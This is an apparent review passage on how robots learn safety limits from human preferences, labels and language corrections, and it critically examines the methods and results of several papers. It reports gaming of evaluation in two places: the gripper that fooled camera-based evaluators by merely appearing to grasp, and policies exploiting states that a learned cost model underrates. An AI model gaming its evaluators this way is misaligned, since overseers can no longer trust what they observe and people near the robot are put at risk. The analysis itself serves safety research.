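Training and wording can change which rule people follow. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, trained people to apply either total reward or regret, and their answers then closely followed the rule they had learned. For one of the rules, the training had no effect on a new task, possibly because it had tired people. Changing only the question helped in some settings. A team collecting safety judgements should test its question as carefully as its algorithm,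 since "which clip is better?" and "in which clip did the robot take fewer risks?" may get different answers.

People also judge behaviour by how it looks. In *Residual Reward Models* (2025), five volunteers compared clips with each clip's true score displayed above it. In some ambiguous pairs, most volunteers still preferred the lower-scoring clip because the other looked clumsy or indirect. A robot that slows down and detours around someone's chair may look clumsy too.

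### Disagreement between raters and between views

People disagree about danger even when they only read text, as Dai and colleagues' crowdworkers did. A person's answer about a robot may also depend on how they watch it.

de Heuvel, Marta and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of VR and 2D Interfaces on Human Feedback*, asked 31 people to compare paths of a small wheeled robot driving near a person. Each participant judged the same 25 pairs in virtual reality, in a video from above and in a first-person video, which gave 2,325 judgements in total. For any two of these views, participants gave the same answer only 67% to 69% of the time, when random answers would match 50% of the time.

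Some of this inconsistency may be unrelated to the view. Nobody judged the same pair twice in the same view, so we can't tell how often people would have changed their answers anyway. More worryingly, when people's answers differed between views, they tended to prefer shorter, more direct paths on a flat screen than in virtual reality, and these paths sometimes passed closer to the person. De Heuvel and colleagues did not test this difference for statistical significance.

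They then trained a policy on the judgements from each view and ran each one 1,000 times in simulation.

| Policy | Average closest distance to the person | Runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|
| No human preferences | 1.25 m | 5.2% |
| Virtual reality | 1.33 m | 5.8% |
| Video from above | 1.20 m | 5.8% |
| First-person video | 1.28 m | 4.9% |

The policy trained on preferences given in virtual reality kept furthest from the person, but it didn't collide less often than the policy trained without preferences. The differences in collision rate are small enough to be due to chance. The robot could hardly have learned much about collisions from the preferences, because the researchers had removed every path that ended in one before showing the clips.

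The format of the question can also prevent people from reporting a judgement. In *PAWS* (2026), ten people each compared 50 pairs of robot clips for each of two tasks. They had to choose one clip from every pair, so a rater who found both clips dangerous could not report this.

When raters disagree, a learning algorithm needs some way to handle the minority's preferences. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) describes a way to learn one representative reward from varied and noisy preferences. This is reasonable for style but risky for safety limits. If nine raters out of ten are happy with an arm 10 cm away, the robot may still be used next to the tenth. Lin and Brown instead model each person's choices using a shared reward plus a personal one, which can separate a common dislike of danger from individual tastes.

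### The gripper that only appeared to grasp

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reported a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its gripper between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to be holding the object. The evaluators, who saw a flat video, approved this behaviour.

From that camera, hovering in front of the object looked the same as grasping it, so the evaluators rewarded both. The policy learned a behaviour that earned approval without doing the task, which required no intention to deceive on the robot's part.

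OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped evaluators judge depth. A second camera might have worked too. Neither would help evaluators judge forces, which they can't see from any angle. They would need sensor readings next to the picture, or the engineer would have to set a limit on the measured force directly.

### Corrections in words

A demonstration that avoids a laptop doesn't show whether the person cares about laptops, electronics or that side of the table, but the person can say which in a sentence. *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026) describes FLEX, a system from MIT and New York University that uses sentences to change which features of a scene a robot takes into account.

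In FLEX, the reward for a trajectory is a weighted sum of features, such as its distance from the laptop:

$$R_\theta(\tau)=\theta^\top\Phi(\tau)$$

Φ is the list of features and θ is the list of weights. When someone types "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!", a language model, GPT-4o in the experiments, edits Φ in three steps:

1. ADD checks whether the existing features cover the complaint. If they don't, the model names a new feature, here distance from the laptop, and writes the code to compute it.
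2. GENERALIZE looks for the broader intention and rewrites the feature to match, so that it covers phones and other electronics as well.
3. MASK goes through the features one by one and removes those that no longer seem relevant, such as distance from a wooden bowl.

The robot then learns the weights from demonstrations. The GENERALIZE step is the most useful for safety because it can protect the phone before anyone has spilled coffee on it.

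The researchers scored each path from 0 (worst possible) to 1 (best possible). In seven simple grid scenarios, FLEX scored between 0.91 and 1.00. A method that could only add features scored between 0.59 and 1.00, and one that asked the language model once to rewrite the whole list scored between 0.64 and 0.99. On a simulated robot arm, FLEX learned the intended reward after one or two corrections and maintained its performance with further corrections.

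Twelve people then typed their own corrections. They watched a simulated arm rather than a real one because some of the competing methods produced erratic movements. They rated FLEX significantly higher than the add-only method for task performance, understanding their intent and avoiding unintended consequences. The researchers told them which preference to teach and showed them the ideal path, so the study did not test whether people can put their own limits into words. In a separate test, the team combined the typed corrections with an expert's demonstrations on a real arm, and FLEX again learned the intended reward.

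FLEX ignores how strongly a person feels. If someone says "stay even further away from the laptop", it records that the laptop matters but not that the distance should increase, and a safety limit has to specify that distance. With MASK, a language model that wrongly judged a feature irrelevant could remove a protection that someone had asked for earlier, a risk the experiments didn't measure. The researchers also note that the language model's common sense fails for unusual personal preferences, which could include those of someone with a painful shoulder.

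*ROSETTA* (Srivastava et al., 2026) turns free-form comments into reward function code. Across 116 preferences, the robot succeeded at its task 87% of the time on average and human satisfaction was 86%, but neither figure measures harm.

### Asking for the reason

Reasons are most useful when they accompany another signal. If someone takes over as the robot puts a mug on a plate, the recording shows an acceptable correction but not whether the problem was the mug's tilt, speed or position. In *OOPSIERECOVER*, Bahety, Peri and colleagues (2026) also asked people to describe the problem, for example "keep the mug upright when placing it on the plate". This description identifies which part of the correction matters.

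With five to eight such corrections per task, the method raised average progress on real-world tasks from 35.1% to 61.0%, and the corrections carried over to new objects and scenes. The failures Bahety and colleagues had in mind included collisions and dropped objects, but task progress doesn't measure how many of those the robot avoided.

People can also give reasons for a preference. Peng, Sun and colleagues asked people which example they preferred and which features made it better. They tested this on one-step choices involving images and text, so it remains to be shown how well people can pick out the relevant features of a 20-second robot trip.

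## How can safety limits be inferred from human judgements?

Suppose someone guides the kitchen robot through the cup task four times, and the cup never passes over the seated person's lap or through the far corner of the room. A human observer would guess that the lap is forbidden and the corner is merely out of the way. The recordings don't show this difference, because neither place appears in them.

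Most methods for inferring such unstated limits first learn a cost function from human behaviour or judgements, then train a policy to earn reward while keeping that cost within a budget.

### Limits from demonstrations

The demonstrator's four trips are stronger evidence of a limit on the lap than on the corner. Crossing the lap is the quickest route, so someone who wanted a fast delivery and had no objection might take it 90% of the time. The chance of four detours in a row would then be 0.1⁴, or 1 in 10,000, so a hidden limit is a much better explanation. The same person might visit the corner once in 1,000 trips even if it were allowed. The chance of four trips without a visit would then be 0.996, so their absence is almost no evidence of a limit there.

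*Inverse constrained reinforcement learning* uses this reasoning. A typical algorithm trains a policy to maximise a known reward, compares where the policy goes with where the experts went, and raises the penalty for places that only the policy visits. It repeats this until the policy behaves like the experts. Li and colleagues trace the approach to work from 2020 and note that later versions handle more complex robots and estimate their own uncertainty.

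Lin and Brown point out that these methods assume access to the task reward behind the demonstrations, which means knowing what the demonstrator wanted. If the demonstrator took the detour to show the robot more of the room, the algorithm would wrongly conclude that the lap was forbidden.

The learned limit also depends on the demonstrator's equipment, because Qadri and colleagues showed that this kind of learning recovers the states from which failure is unavoidable, rather than the failures themselves. For example, a half-empty cup allows harder braking than a full one, so a limit learned with it would be too loose for a full cup.

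### From one label to a thousand costs

*Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) learns the limit from safety labels. Its algorithm, RLSF, is given the reward function and the budget, and learns only the cost, which is 1 for an unsafe step and 0 for a safe one.

1. The current policy produces some runs.
2. The software selects runs that contain enough unfamiliar states.
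3. An evaluator watches each selected run, then labels it segment by segment. A segment is unsafe if it contains even one unsafe state. In simple tasks, the segment can be the whole run.
4. A classifier learns from these labels which steps are unsafe.
5. Reinforcement learning updates the policy, with a Lagrange multiplier on the learned cost, and the cycle starts again.

The difficulty lies in step 4. If p_t is the probability that step t is safe, the whole segment is safe with probability

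$$P(\text{segment safe})=\prod_{t} p_t$$

With 1,000 steps that are each 99% likely to be safe, this product is about 0.00004. When Chirra and colleagues fitted the formula directly, the training signal quickly vanished or exploded. RLSF therefore gives every step the label of its segment and trains an ordinary classifier. The ideal classifier would estimate

$$p_{\text{safe}}(s,a)=\frac{n_{\text{safe}}(s,a)}{n_{\text{safe}}(s,a)+n_{\text{unsafe}}(s,a)}$$

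where the two counts are how often that state and action occur in safe and unsafe segments. The learned cost is 1 if the estimate is below one half.

This shortcut marks many safe states as unsafe, but labels on other runs can correct some of these errors. Suppose an evaluator labels ten runs of the cup task, and the robot's elbow brushes the person in four of them. Suppose also that each situation below lasts the same amount of time whenever it occurs.

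| Situation | Unsafe runs with it | Safe runs with it | Estimated chance it is safe | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picking up the cup | 4 | 6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Elbow 12 cm from the shoulder and moving closer | 4 | 1 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Elbow touching the shoulder | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The classifier labels the pick-up safe because it also happens in safe runs. It wrongly labels the approach unsafe because the approach rarely happens without a brush. If nine of the ten runs had been unsafe, the estimate for picking up the cup would have fallen to 0.1, and the robot would have learned to leave the cup alone. Chirra and colleagues faced this problem in their driving tasks, where an untrained policy was so dangerous that every long segment would have been unsafe, so they used one-step segments.

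Mistakes in the learned cost all make the robot more cautious. An unsafe step never occurs in a correctly labelled safe segment, so its learned cost is always 1, and only safe steps can get the wrong cost. Chirra and colleagues use this to prove that a policy that keeps the learned cost within the budget also keeps the true cost within it. The proof requires correct labels, feedback on every state, and a classifier that reaches the ideal estimate.

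More labels or shorter segments reduce the excess caution. An engineer can also raise the budget by an amount δ to compensate. This improved performance in the Car Circle task, but the guarantee fails if δ exceeds the true overestimate, which nobody knows in advance.

### Which runs to show, and how many

To choose runs for labelling, RLSF multiplies each state by a random matrix and keeps only the signs of the result as a code. Similar states usually get the same code. A state is new if its code has never appeared in a labelled run, and the evaluator sees only runs with enough new states. As the policy settles, fewer runs qualify, so the evaluator gets fewer questions. In a comparison with about 2,000 questions per method, this method worked better than choosing runs at random or by the classifier's uncertainty.

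A script with access to the true cost supplied all the feedback in these experiments. In seven tasks, each label covered a whole run of up to 1,000 steps. In one of these tasks, Point Circle, a simple robot circles between two boundaries. About 890 labelled runs reduced violations there to 1.9% of steps, compared with 11% and 35% for two rival methods that received a label on every run. The best policy trained on the true cost reached 0.4%.

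Tasks with small obstacles needed a label for every step, because contacts were too brief to locate from a label on a longer segment. In Point Goal, the script labelled about 7,900 runs of 1,000 steps, nearly eight million steps in all. A person labelling one step a second would have to work for three months without a break. Chirra and colleagues acknowledge that such labels are expensive and that the method still needs testing with people.

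They also reused a cost function learned on the simple robot to train a four-legged one. In the Goal task, the new robot's average cost was 37 against a limit of 40, slightly below the 41 it reached with the true cost. To make the transfer possible, they left the robot's own speed and acceleration out of the cost function. This omission would be dangerous for the cup robot, whose speed determines whether it can stop in time.

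### A correct ranking with the wrong average

In March 2026, Li and colleagues identified a different problem in methods that learn costs from comparisons and safety labels, as Safe RLHF does. The learned cost model can correctly rank every run and classify each as safe or unsafe, but still give the wrong result for whether the policy meets its cost budget.

Suppose nine runs of the cup robot each have a true cost of 10, and in the tenth it leans on the person, for a cost of 200. The average is 29, which exceeds a budget of 20. The learned model puts the boundary between safe and unsafe at zero, and might assign −1 to each of the nine good runs and 2 to the bad one. These values classify every run correctly, but their average is −0.7, so the policy appears to be within budget.

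Li and colleagues' method, PbCRL, adds a *dead zone* of width δ above the boundary. The training penalty for a run with predicted cost Ĉ becomes

$$-\log\sigma(-\hat{C})\ \text{ if the run is safe},\qquad -\log\sigma(\hat{C}-\delta)\ \text{ if it is unsafe}$$

where σ converts a cost into a probability, as in Safe RLHF. With δ = 1, the penalty on the bad run rises from 0.13 to 0.31, which pushes its predicted cost further up. Li and colleagues prove that this gives the predictions more very high costs than the standard method does. The proof doesn't show that the costs become high enough. In the example, the bad run's predicted cost would have to exceed 9 before the average became positive.

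The width of the dead zone, δ, affects whether the policy stays within the cost limit. In the Goal task, which had a limit of 20, the average true cost was 27.5 with δ = 0.1, 18.5 with δ = 1, and 16.5 with δ = 2, though the robot also earned less reward at δ = 2. PbCRL starts with a fixed width and adjusts it during policy training so that the share of runs it classifies as unsafe matches the share the evaluator labels unsafe. Another term in the loss spreads out the predicted costs, giving the policy a clearer learning signal.

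The feedback for the robot tasks was again simulated. Each method had 20,000 queries, and PbCRL used 18,000 before policy training and 2,000 during it. The table gives average reward and true cost over five training runs on three navigation tasks. "Standard comparisons" is Safe RLHF's cost learning adapted to control.

| Task and cost limit | True cost known | PbCRL | RLSF | Standard comparisons |
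|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (20) | reward 23.5, cost 20.7 | 23.4, 18.5 | 5.8, 8.2 | 24.3, 27.0 |
| Push (35) | 4.8, 36.2 | 3.2, 34.9 | 1.1, 20.1 | 4.1, 41.9 |
| Button (40) | 9.0, 38.3 | 8.7, 37.5 | −2.0, 4.3 | 9.0, 50.8 |

PbCRL was the only method that stayed within all three limits and still did the tasks reasonably well. Its advantage was smaller elsewhere, and on the walking robot Walker2d, standard comparisons also met the limit and earned more reward.

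RLSF did badly here partly because it received labels on whole runs, whereas Chirra and colleagues used one-step labels for Goal and Push. The comparison still seems reasonable when the labelling budget is limited, because one-step labels would have used up 20,000 queries in 20 runs.

Li and colleagues compared PbCRL with keeping the standard cost model and tightening its budget. On the Goal task, they trained the standard model with limits of 18, 15 and 10. The true cost fell, but the balance between reward and safety was worse than PbCRL's. They add that when a limit exists only in people's labels, an engineer cannot know how much to tighten the budget.

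A more serious concern is that the 18,000 early queries used runs from a type of agent that, elsewhere in the paper, learns from the true cost. A team that needed to infer the cost would not have such an agent.

Li and colleagues also list noise-free feedback as an assumption. When they corrupted 5% or 10% of the preference labels in the Goal task, the distribution of PbCRL's predicted costs was still closer to the true distribution than the standard method's was. At 30%, this advantage disappeared.

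### Safety hidden in mixed preferences

People also reveal safety limits when they aren't asked about safety, because users with different goals can still share a dislike of danger. In May 2026, Lin and Brown tried to extract this shared dislike from ordinary preferences and apply it to new tasks.

The simplest method fits one reward model to everyone's preferences and adds its output to the reward for the new task. But the model also learns the majority's goals. If most users like slow deliveries, it will penalise speed even in an empty kitchen. Lin and Brown prove that once one group supplies a large enough share of the data, the model ranks all trajectories exactly as that group does.

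Their alternative limits the robot's behaviour without producing a cost function. An encoder compresses 16 comparisons from one user into four numbers that represent that user's tastes. A low-level policy learns to behave the way a user with those tastes would prefer. For a new task, a high-level policy chooses the four numbers at each step to maximise only that task's reward. The robot can then combine only behaviours that some user would approve of, which excludes unsafe ones because all users dislike them.

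Lin and Brown tested this on six simulated tasks with simulated users. Each type of user judged 5,000 sets of 16 pairs, for a total of 160,000 or 320,000 labels per task. The table shows averages over the six tasks. Rewards are relative to a method that knew the true safety rule, and costs are relative to one that ignored safety.

| Method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the true safety rule | 1.00 | 0.01 |
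| Ignores safety | 1.46 | 1.00 |
| Learns from preferences about safety alone | 1.04 | 0.01 |
| Adds one shared reward model, with equal weight | 0.82 | 0.05 |
| Lin and Brown, two versions | 0.92 and 0.93 | 0.02 and 0.03 |

Asking about safety separately gave the best results of any method that had to learn the rule. Lin and Brown's approach is more useful when a team already has a large set of mixed preferences. It was also less affected when one group supplied ten times as much data as the others.

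The method's safety is sensitive to labelling errors. When Lin and Brown randomly flipped more of the labels, violations increased but task reward barely changed, so an engineer monitoring only task success would have missed the problem. They also acknowledge that users may disagree about what is safe.

Lin and Brown prove that combining the behaviours is safe if each one is optimal and a safe way to continue exists. Switching behaviours mid-run could break these conditions. Suppose the cup robot changes from a fast behaviour to a gentle one while moving at 0.8 metres a second, 33 cm from the person. It could still stop with 1 cm to spare, but the gentle behaviour may never have learned to brake from that speed.

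### Asking whether each clip is safe

Only one of the three constraint-learning papers from 2026 relied on real people for its control experiments. Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, published in July, taught a car in a racing video game to stay off the grass. Their method, DROPJ, has four steps:

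1. A neural network learns to predict the game's next image from 600 recorded drives. This *world model* serves as a practice simulator.
2. A person drives in the simulator for about five minutes and deliberately makes some mistakes.
3. The person sees 500 pairs of clips from those drives and says whether each clip is safe. If both are, the person also says which is better.
4. In the actual game, the car's planner imagines many random sequences of actions, picks the one with the highest predicted reward, carries out the first few actions and plans again.

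The safety answers serve as reasons for the preferences and affect the training target. The target is 0.75 when a person simply prefers the first clip, and 1 when they prefer it because the second clip is unsafe. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a target of 0.75 corresponds to the first clip having a total reward ln 3, or about 1.1, higher than the second. No finite difference fully meets a target of 1, so training keeps pushing the rewards of safe and unsafe clips apart.

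The feedback took about 66 minutes, compared with 59 for the same number of plain preferences. At the same speed, Li and colleagues' 20,000 queries would take a person about 44 hours, and Lin and Brown's 320,000 labels about 700 hours.

The car spent significantly less time on the grass with the reasons included than with plain preferences (p = 0.004) or preferences that allowed ties (p = 0.02). It earned less reward than the version with ties because it slowed down for bends. These tests compared the best model from each method over ten drives, so they don't show how much the results would vary with other labellers. A second person labelled the same clips, but two labellers are still very few.

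Kazantzidis and colleagues then corrupted some of the answers. DROPJ still worked well when 60% of the answers about pairs of safe clips were wrong. Wrong answers about pairs that included an unsafe clip were much more harmful, and the method failed once more than 15% of those answers were wrong.

The car never touched the grass during training, whereas a car trained in the game with conventional reinforcement learning spent about 50,000 steps on it. But the recorded drives had to include some unsafe driving so that the world model could learn what it looked like. Kazantzidis and colleagues say such recordings could come from past failures or from controlled tests, such as having a robot drop plastic cups instead of porcelain ones.

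DROPJ learns a reward but no safety limit. If both clips in a pair are unsafe, the training target is 0.5, the same as for two equally good clips, even if one car only touches the verge and the other never leaves the grass. The planner always chooses the best sequence it has imagined, even if that sequence is unsafe. The reward model can also rely on the wrong feature. When the researchers changed the colours of both the road and the grass, performance fell sharply, probably because the model had learned to reward grey and penalise green.

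### How a policy exploits a learned limit

A policy tends to drift towards states where the cost model underestimates danger. This happened with the standard comparison method in Li and colleagues' Goal task, where the policy's average predicted cost was 0.12, almost exactly at the learned limit of zero, but its true cost was 35% over the real limit.

Accuracy, the usual test of a cost model, would not have revealed this. The standard model was 85% accurate and PbCRL's was 87%. On the Button task the standard model was slightly more accurate, at 82% against 80%, but its policy exceeded the limit by more than a quarter.

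Fresh labels during policy training help the policy meet safety limits. Li and colleagues tested this on two tasks. PbCRL met the limits on both with its last 2,000 queries but exceeded them without those queries, with a cost of 22.7 on Goal and 37.5 on Push. Chirra and colleagues suggest that fresh labels help because the policy visits states whose danger the model underestimates, which lets the evaluator correct the error. The policy avoids states whose danger the model overestimates, so those errors persist. Continued feedback should therefore correct the dangerous errors but leave the policy somewhat too cautious.

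Safety limits can be inferred from human judgements only if the evaluator sees the relevant runs. RLSF selects unfamiliar states for evaluation, so it could miss a failure that involves only familiar states. In one such failure, a gripper hovered in front of an object and appeared to grasp it. Hovering would no longer count as new after the first few runs. RoboLongR, from October 2026, instead searches for recurring failures that its reward model scores highly.

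In the kitchen, a search like this could start with the runs with the lowest predicted cost and check them against a separate measurement, such as a force sensor on the elbow. If several of them included a brush against the shoulder, people could label those runs and the team could retrain the cost model.

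## Can a safe policy be learned without first modelling reward and cost?

Some algorithms fit the policy directly to people's judgements, without modelling reward or cost, so that it can't exploit errors in a learned cost model. In simulation, one such algorithm stayed within its cost limits on most tasks, but it often earned less reward, and copying the safe recordings worked about as well.

### From regret to a policy

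Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, start from the regret model of Knox and colleagues, in which people prefer the clip whose decisions fell less far short of the best available. For a single action, the *optimal advantage* measures this shortfall:

$$A^*(s,a)=Q^*(s,a)-V^*(s)$$

V* is the best total reward still available from state s, and Q* is the best total if the robot takes action a first. The sum of the advantages over a clip is the negative of the clip's regret.

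The method also needs a reference policy, π_ref, which is usually a behaviour clone. If training rewards a policy for progress but penalises it for straying from the reference, the best policy is

$$\pi^*(a\mid s)=\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,e^{A^*(s,a)/\alpha}$$

where a larger α keeps the policy closer to the reference. Taking logarithms gives

$$A^*(s,a)=\alpha\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)}$$

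The policy therefore already contains the advantages, and there is no need to learn them separately. Contrastive preference learning (CPL) gives each clip a score, S, by adding up these log-ratios for the policy in training. It then puts the scores into the Bradley-Terry formula. If a person prefers clip A to clip B, the loss is

$$L=-\log\frac{e^{S(A)}}{e^{S(A)}+e^{S(B)}},\qquad S=\alpha\sum_t \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

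(This leaves out an optional discount on later steps.)

Suppose two clips of the cup robot, A and B, start in the same state and last two steps each. The person prefers A, and α is 1.

| Clip | Action | Reference probability | Policy probability | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, step 1 | Slow down | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| A, step 2 | Steer around the chair | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.41 |
| B, step 1 | Speed up | 0.4 | 0.2 | −0.69 |
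| B, step 2 | Keep straight on | 0.4 | 0.3 | −0.29 |

Before training, the policy equals the reference, so both scores are 0 and the loss is 0.69. With the probabilities in the table, A scores 0.81 and B scores −0.98. The formula gives a probability of 0.86 that the person prefers A, and the loss falls to 0.15. Training needs only supervised learning, without any trial and error. When the clips are one step long and start in the same state, the method becomes direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common way to fine-tune chatbots.

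Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the optimal policy if it has unlimited comparisons from people who follow the regret model. With limited data, many policies fit the comparisons equally well, and some are dangerous. For example, the policy could divide both first-step probabilities by ten, to 0.06 and 0.02, and give the remaining 92% to an action that neither clip contains, such as swerving towards the person. Both scores would drop by 2.3, so the difference between them would stay the same, and so would the loss.

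To discourage this, they multiply the rejected clip's score by a number λ between 0 and 1. With λ = 0.5, the switch to swerving would raise the loss from 0.24 to 0.62. The multiplier keeps the policy near actions in the data, whether or not those actions are safe.

When each clip appeared in only one comparison, Contrastive Preference Learning (CPL) had a higher success rate than a two-stage method on five of six simulated robot-arm tasks. When both methods learned from images, CPL trained in 10.2 hours, compared with 16.5 for the two-stage method, and used about a fifth as many parameters. The experiments did not measure harm.

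### How PreSa adds safety labels

Gong and colleagues extended this approach in December 2025 with PreSa, short for "preference and safety alignment". People compare two clips on task progress alone and separately label each clip safe or unsafe. In Safe RLHF, people also judge which response is more harmful, but PreSa doesn't require that comparison.

The comparisons train the policy with the CPL loss. For the safety labels, PreSa scores each clip σ with the same log-ratios and a separate coefficient β:

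$$\psi(\sigma)=\beta\sum_t\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

A high score means that the policy has become more likely than the reference to act as the robot did in the clip. PreSa compares the score with z, the average score of the recorded clips, and treats the result as a prediction of the label y, which is +1 for safe and −1 for unsafe:

$$p(y\mid\sigma)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-y(\psi(\sigma)-z)}}$$

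Suppose that in the example above clip A is safe, clip B is unsafe and β is 1. The average score is −0.09, so PreSa gives each correct label a probability of 0.71. Training requires the average of these probabilities over the whole dataset to reach a threshold δ, which was 0.9 in the SafetyGym tasks:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}[L]\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[p(y\mid\sigma)]\ge\delta$$

A Lagrange multiplier ν combines the two goals:

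$$\min_\theta\max_{\nu\ge0}\ \mathbb{E}[L]+\nu\big(\delta-\mathbb{E}[p(y\mid\sigma)]\big)$$

Since 0.71 is below 0.9, ν rises, and the updates make the actions in safe clips more likely and those in unsafe clips less likely. If people prefer an unsafe clip because it finishes the task faster, the preference term makes its actions more likely while the safety term makes them less likely, and ν sets their relative weight.

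The threshold δ describes how well, on average, the policy's probabilities separate safe recordings from unsafe ones. A value of 0.9 therefore doesn't mean that the robot is safe 90% of the time. If the correct label has a probability of 0.98 for each of nine clips and 0.2 for a tenth, the average is just over 0.9. But the tenth clip could show the arm hitting someone, and the policy would have become more likely than average to repeat it.

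### A stricter budget for each clip

A cost budget normally covers a whole run, but PreSa needs a safety label for each clip, so Gong and colleagues scale the budget to the clip's length. If the budget is 25 over 1,000 steps, a clip of 100 steps gets a budget of 2.5. A clip with a cost of 10 is then labelled unsafe, even if the robot incurs no other cost and finishes the run 15 below budget.

This rule is stricter than the original. If all ten clips in a run cost at most 2.5, the run costs at most 25, but a run can stay within its budget of 25 even if one clip costs more than 2.5. The rule suits tasks where harm is spread evenly, but it is too strict for tasks where a robot has to pass close to someone once.

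A stricter label still misses danger that appears only after the clip ends. In the fast-pass example, a clip of the approach alone would be labelled safe, so a policy could learn to speed towards people.

Labelling whole runs seems to avoid much of this problem. In *Certified Safety Curation*, Haroon and Fleming (2026) used the true costs to identify safe clips from 15 simulated tasks. Policies cloned from these clips met the budget on only two tasks, while policies cloned from whole runs that had stayed within budget met it on 12. Haroon and Fleming suggest that cutting runs into clips breaks up manoeuvres that avoid danger over many steps.

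### What happened in the experiments

Gong and colleagues tested PreSa on DSRL, a benchmark of recorded runs from 38 simulated driving, walking and navigation tasks. A script generated 10,000 pairs of clips for each task, chose the clip with the higher total reward and labelled both clips from their true costs. They compared PreSa with their adaptation of Safe RLHF, which uses CDT to learn the policy.

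The paper's main table covers 17 "representative" tasks, and an appendix covers all 38. A reward of 0 is the lowest in the benchmark's data, and 1 is the highest. The cost limit is 1.

| Tasks | PreSa reward | PreSa cost | Adapted Safe RLHF reward | Adapted Safe RLHF cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyGym, 10 selected | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 1.50 |
| SafetyGym, all 21 | 0.25 | 1.23 | 0.32 | 1.70 |
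| BulletGym, 4 selected | 0.28 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 1.71 |
| BulletGym, all 8 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 0.59 | 1.49 |
| MetaDrive, 3 selected | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 1.28 |
| MetaDrive, all 9 | 0.32 | 0.51 | 0.37 | 1.25 |

PreSa's average cost was lower in every group. But the selected tasks make PreSa look safer than it was across all of SafetyGym, where its average cost exceeded the limit. The first row also seems to contain an error, because the ten individual costs average 0.89 rather than 0.78.

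PreSa exceeded the cost limit on seven of the 38 tasks, and the adapted Safe RLHF exceeded it on 26. Some of PreSa's failures were severe, with costs of 5.89 times the limit on HopperVelocity, 4.11 times on HalfCheetahVelocity and 3.78 times on AntCircle. The adapted Safe RLHF had a lower cost on all three. On HopperVelocity and HalfCheetahVelocity, even a policy cloned from the safe clips stayed within the limit and earned more reward than PreSa.

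These figures are also averages over three versions of each cost limit. On DroneCircle, PreSa's cost was 1.34 under the strictest limit, although its average of 0.72 looks safe.

On the selected BulletGym tasks, PreSa's reward was about half that of the adapted Safe RLHF. Some of this loss was probably avoidable. On BallCircle, for example, PreSa's reward was 0.22 against Safe RLHF's 0.68, while its cost was only 3% of the limit. On PointButton2, PreSa's reward was −0.10, lower than anything in the benchmark's data.

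Cloning whole safe runs is a stronger baseline. It averaged a reward of 0.34 and a cost of 0.75 on SafetyGym, better than PreSa on both. On BulletGym it earned more reward (0.52 against 0.41) at almost the same cost, but PreSa did better on both measures on MetaDrive. Gong and colleagues group this method with those that use the true reward and cost, but it needs only a yes-or-no safety label for each run, which a person could supply.

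### Sensitivity to settings and labels

PreSa's safety depended on its settings. On BulletGym, the average cost was 0.81 with α = 0.2, but 1.26, 2.12 and 1.35 with α = 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Lowering δ from 0.95 to 0.55 raised the reward from 0.41 to 0.51 and the cost from 0.81 to 2.54. Gong and colleagues call the method robust to α, which is hard to reconcile with these averages. An engineer without access to the true cost would have to find a good setting by running candidate policies and measuring the harm.

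PreSa handled limited or faulty labels better. Its average BulletGym cost was 0.84 with 2,000 pairs instead of 10,000, but rose to 1.09 with 500. When the researchers randomly flipped 10% of the safety labels on four BulletGym tasks, PreSa stayed within the limit on all four. With 30% flipped, it exceeded the limit on two.

### Driving with human labels

The same team also collected feedback from people on two simulated driving tasks, crossing an intersection and making a U-turn. The labellers gave task preferences, safety labels and overall preferences in separate sessions, so that one kind of answer would not influence another. People then judged the trained policies without knowing which method had produced each drive.

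| Method | Safe at the intersection | Safe on the U-turn | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| PreSa | 87% | 83% | 85% |
| CPL with overall preferences | 80% | 73% | 77% |
| Adapted Safe RLHF | 70% | 55% | 63% |

People also rated PreSa highest for completing the task. The comparison with CPL supports asking people about safety separately, though the gap is only eight percentage points and the judges saw just ten drives per method across three training runs. About one in seven PreSa drives was still unsafe, which would be alarming on a real road.

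### A guarantee about recordings

Gong and colleagues prove a bound that, they argue, means a policy that looks safe on the training data "will, with high confidence, remain safe when deployed". Let F̂ be the average probability of the correct label on N recorded clips, and F the same average over all clips that the same source could produce. With probability at least 1 − τ,

$$|F-\hat F|\ \le\ 2\mathfrak{R}_N+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\tau)}{2N}}$$

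The first term on the right is larger for more flexible policy networks, and the paper does not calculate it. With 20,000 independent clips and τ = 0.05, the second term is about 0.01.

The bound assumes that new clips come from the same source as the training data, an assumption that may fail once the policy controls the robot. Suppose two policies behave identically in every state that the recordings could contain. If the arm drifts 5 cm beyond those states, one policy steers it back and the other accelerates it towards the person. F and F̂ are the same for both policies, so the bound can't distinguish them and does not establish safety in deployment, however many clips there are.

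Haroon and Fleming measured a similar gap between safe data and safe behaviour. Their method can certify, with a stated confidence, that at most 25% of the runs selected for training are over budget. They say this guarantee covers the data, not the policy. On the Swimmer task, only 14.5% of the selected runs were over budget, but the policy cloned from them had an average cost of 59 against a budget of 20. On three of the 15 tasks, policies went over budget even when none of the runs in their training sets did.

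### Using a safety model to choose the data

*Certified Safety Curation*, published in September 2026, also tested a compromise between direct and two-stage learning. The method fits a safety model to comparisons of short clips, as a two-stage method would. It then averages the model's scores over each recorded run and trains a policy to imitate the safest runs, rather than to maximise the scores.

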